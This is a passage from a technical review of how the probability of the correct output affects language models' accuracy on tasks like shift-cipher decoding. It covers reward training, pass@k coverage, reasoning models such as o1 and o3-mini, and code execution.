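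The formula also treats every question separately, while a network uses the same parameters for all of them. A user's coded message will almost never have been a training question, so the result depends on what the network learned from other questions. Rewards for decoding all kinds of strings, including nonsense, should teach a model to follow its decoding steps. But if the rewarded answers are always sensible English, changing the decoded text to make it sensible will often earn a reward. This training could leave the effect intact or even strengthen it.

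### Whether reward training goes beyond the original model

Researchers disagree about how much reward training adds to what a model could already do. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts will probably fail on the first try but has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries.

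Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reward training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts. With a 32-billion-parameter model on the Minerva mathematics problems, the original led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the original model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems. They concluded that the training made the model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but did not give it new ones. Training on the outputs of a stronger model could add new ways of reasoning.

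The formula partly predicts this, since p\* only reweights outputs that the original model could already produce. But reweighting raises the probability of a correct answer on every question, so it could never lower pass@k. Coverage fell, so actual training must also make some correct answers rarer. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) measured both gains and losses for GRPO, a common method of reward training. After training, the model solved 5.4% of problems that the original could not, and failed on 6.3% that the original could solve.

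*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) focuses on problems that the original model solves only occasionally. Its proposed training method did better than the alternatives mostly because the model kept its ability to solve those problems. The evidence covers one model family and two mathematics benchmarks, but it points to a real danger for improbable text. Models produce correct but unlikely answers only occasionally, so reward training could make them lose those answers too.

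Reward training doesn't always reduce coverage. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through 13 stages of reward training on grade-school mathematics. Accuracy on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and coverage with 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. The paper interprets this as the model learning to try first the solutions it already had.

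They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to detect reasoning mistakes they had planted in the problems. The probes worked about equally well at every stage of training, so the model's internal representation of mistakes didn't become clearer. They trained another probe to distinguish early stages of training from late ones. It scored 0.93 at the final answer token, where 0.5 is chance, but did little better than chance on the reasoning steps.

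This fits the cipher results, where the prior had most of its influence on the final answer. If reward training mainly changes how a model gets from its steps to its answer, it changes the part of the process where the prior mattered most. But the probe covered one small model and showed only that something changed at the final token, not that the answer came to depend more on the steps.

Other work finds that reward training does add something. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems the original model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, although losses elsewhere increasingly offset the gains. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no detectable role in reasoning at the start of training and a clear one by the end.

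However, a model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If it solves the problem in 0.1% of attempts, it has about a 77% chance of failing all 256. Training that raised this rate to 2% would make the problem look newly solvable, even though it had only made a rare success more common.

Who is right matters little for output probability, because under greedy decoding, making a rare correct answer the most probable one fixes the error whether or not the ability is new. It matters more whether training raises the probability of unlikely correct answers as reliably as that of likely ones. None of these studies tested this, because they compared problems by difficulty rather than by how probable the answer was.

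### o1 and later reasoning models

The best direct evidence on a reward-trained model is now two years old. McCoy and colleagues tested the September 2024 preview version of o1 on decoding ciphers, decoding Pig Latin, swapping articles and reversing lists of words, and output probability affected its results on all four. On the cipher task, accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

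o1 was far more accurate than GPT-4 on both kinds of sentence, but the gap in accuracy between the two kinds was 45 points for o1 and 38 for GPT-4. In log-odds, the difference was about 2.6 for o1 and 1.9 for GPT-4. These results suggest that o1 improved greatly without a large reduction in the slope. They don't show that the effect grew, because the two log-odds differences are only about one standard error apart if both models were tested on sets of 100 sentences.

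OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought but reported how many tokens it contained. On all four tasks, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. It also used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, though it scored 99.9% with second letters and 100% with first letters. On the harder tests described earlier, o1 was also less accurate on rare tasks than on common ones.

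McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible sources of the effect in o1. The model may tend to generate likely text, as GPT-4 does in its final answers. When it considers several lines of reasoning, it may also be more likely to choose one that ends in a plausible answer.

Musawi and Lu's partial tests of two reasoning models from 2025 fit the second explanation. When QwQ-32B decoded nonsense words, it repeatedly questioned its answers because they weren't English, and it often reached the token limit before giving an answer. It got none right at any shift, while Qwen2.5-32B, a model of the same size that doesn't reason at length, got 8% right at a shift of 3. DeepSeek-R1 was given only one nonsense message and questioned its answer for the same reason, but got it right. Checking whether the result makes sense is a good way to catch errors in most coded messages, but it makes a correct answer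 look wrong when the original message is nonsense.

Later cipher tests show higher accuracy but don't compare probable answers with improbable ones. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, gave o3-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, seven-letter words compiled by Prabhakar and colleagues, all from the most probable bin. With a short instruction and a request to reason step by step, the model decoded 93.6% of them at its low reasoning setting and 98.4% at its high one, across all 25 shifts.

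If o3-mini's log-odds fell by 1.9 between the most and least probable bins, as GPT-4's did on rot-13, a score of 98.4% on the most probable words would imply about 90% on the least probable. If output probability had no effect, o3-mini would score 98.4% on both. Chen and colleagues used 25 words at each shift, or 625 in all, which would be more than enough to tell these outcomes apart. The test would take little extra work because the word lists for the other bins already exist.

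The benchmark *CipherBank* found that models often got people's names wrong on two of its harder ciphers. Names are harder to predict than ordinary words, so low output probability may have contributed to these errors, but the benchmark didn't deliberately vary probability. Longer reasoning helped o3 and o4-mini on Memo Trap, but that task has no items with likely correct answers for comparison.

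No published study appears to have repeated the full comparison of likely and unlikely answers on a reasoning model from 2025 or 2026, so the current size of the effect is unmeasured. It may no longer be 45 points on the cipher, but near-perfect scores on likely words do not show that it has disappeared.

### Running code

Many systems can also write and run programs. McCoy and colleagues expected this to work well on their tasks, and found anecdotally that a version of GPT-4 did much better when it ran code. In the o1 study, they suggest that one way to overcome the effect might be to add components that make no probabilistic judgements, such as modules that execute Python.

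A program for a shift cipher treats *mariner* and *xcbrouw* in the same way. The whole system succeeds if three things go right:

P(correct) = P(program is right) × P(message copied correctly) × P(result reported correctly)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The same program works for every message, so its chance of being right doesn't depend on the answer. It also reduces the effect of task frequency, because changing rot-13 to rot-12 means changing one number.

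The network still has to copy the coded message into the program, and copying isn't always reliable. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro miscopied a substantial fraction of strings, especially repetitive ones. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models copied random letters almost perfectly but ran on too long or stopped too early when copying long runs of the same letter. A model that copies with induction heads finds its place in the original by matching what it has just written, and in a run of identical letters many places match.

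A coded English sentence rarely has long repeats, so copying it should cause few errors. Those errors also shouldn't produce an accuracy gap between likely and unlikely sentences, because both are about equally improbable once coded.

The prior could affect the answer again if the model retypes the program's output. A model that tends to change *prios* to *priors* when it repeats a sentence could make the same change in a correctly decoded message. Showing the program's output directly avoids this.

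Musawi and Lu's experiment shows that a model can write correct code for a task while its own answers still depend on how probable the text is. They asked GPT-4o to write a function for the cipher and then give the answer itself, without running any code. When the researchers ran the functions, every one produced the correct output for both English and nonsense, at every shift. GPT-4o's own answers were often wrong, and they were more accurate for English than for nonsense.

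When a model runs code, the computation happens outside the network trained to predict the next token. This works for a small model as well as a large one, provided it can write the program, so good results with code aren't evidence about whether scale changes the network's own dependence on output probability. That dependence still matters when a model answers without a tool, and when an instruction requires no computation, such as repeating a sentence with its misspelling intact.
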